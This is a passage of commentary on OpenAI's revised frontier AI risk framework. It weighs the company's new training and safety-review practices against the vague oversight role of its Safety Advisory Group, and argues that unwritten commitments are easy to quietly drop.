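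So far, the announced rewrite looks like a correction. A framework that pays too little attention to what can go wrong during training would need fixing even if it were easy to comply with. OpenAI's practice has also become stricter. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model can advance to the next stage. It is vaguer about who checks the reviewers, since the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends the safeguards a model needs under the 2025 framework. This may only be loose wording, but the new framework should make the group's role clear.

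Until then, OpenAI's new practices are announcements that it can change as easily as it made them. Anthropic had to publish a new policy to drop its old commitment, so critics could compare the two versions. If OpenAI shortened its safety reviews next spring, outsiders might not find out, and even if they did, they could not point to a written rule it had broken.
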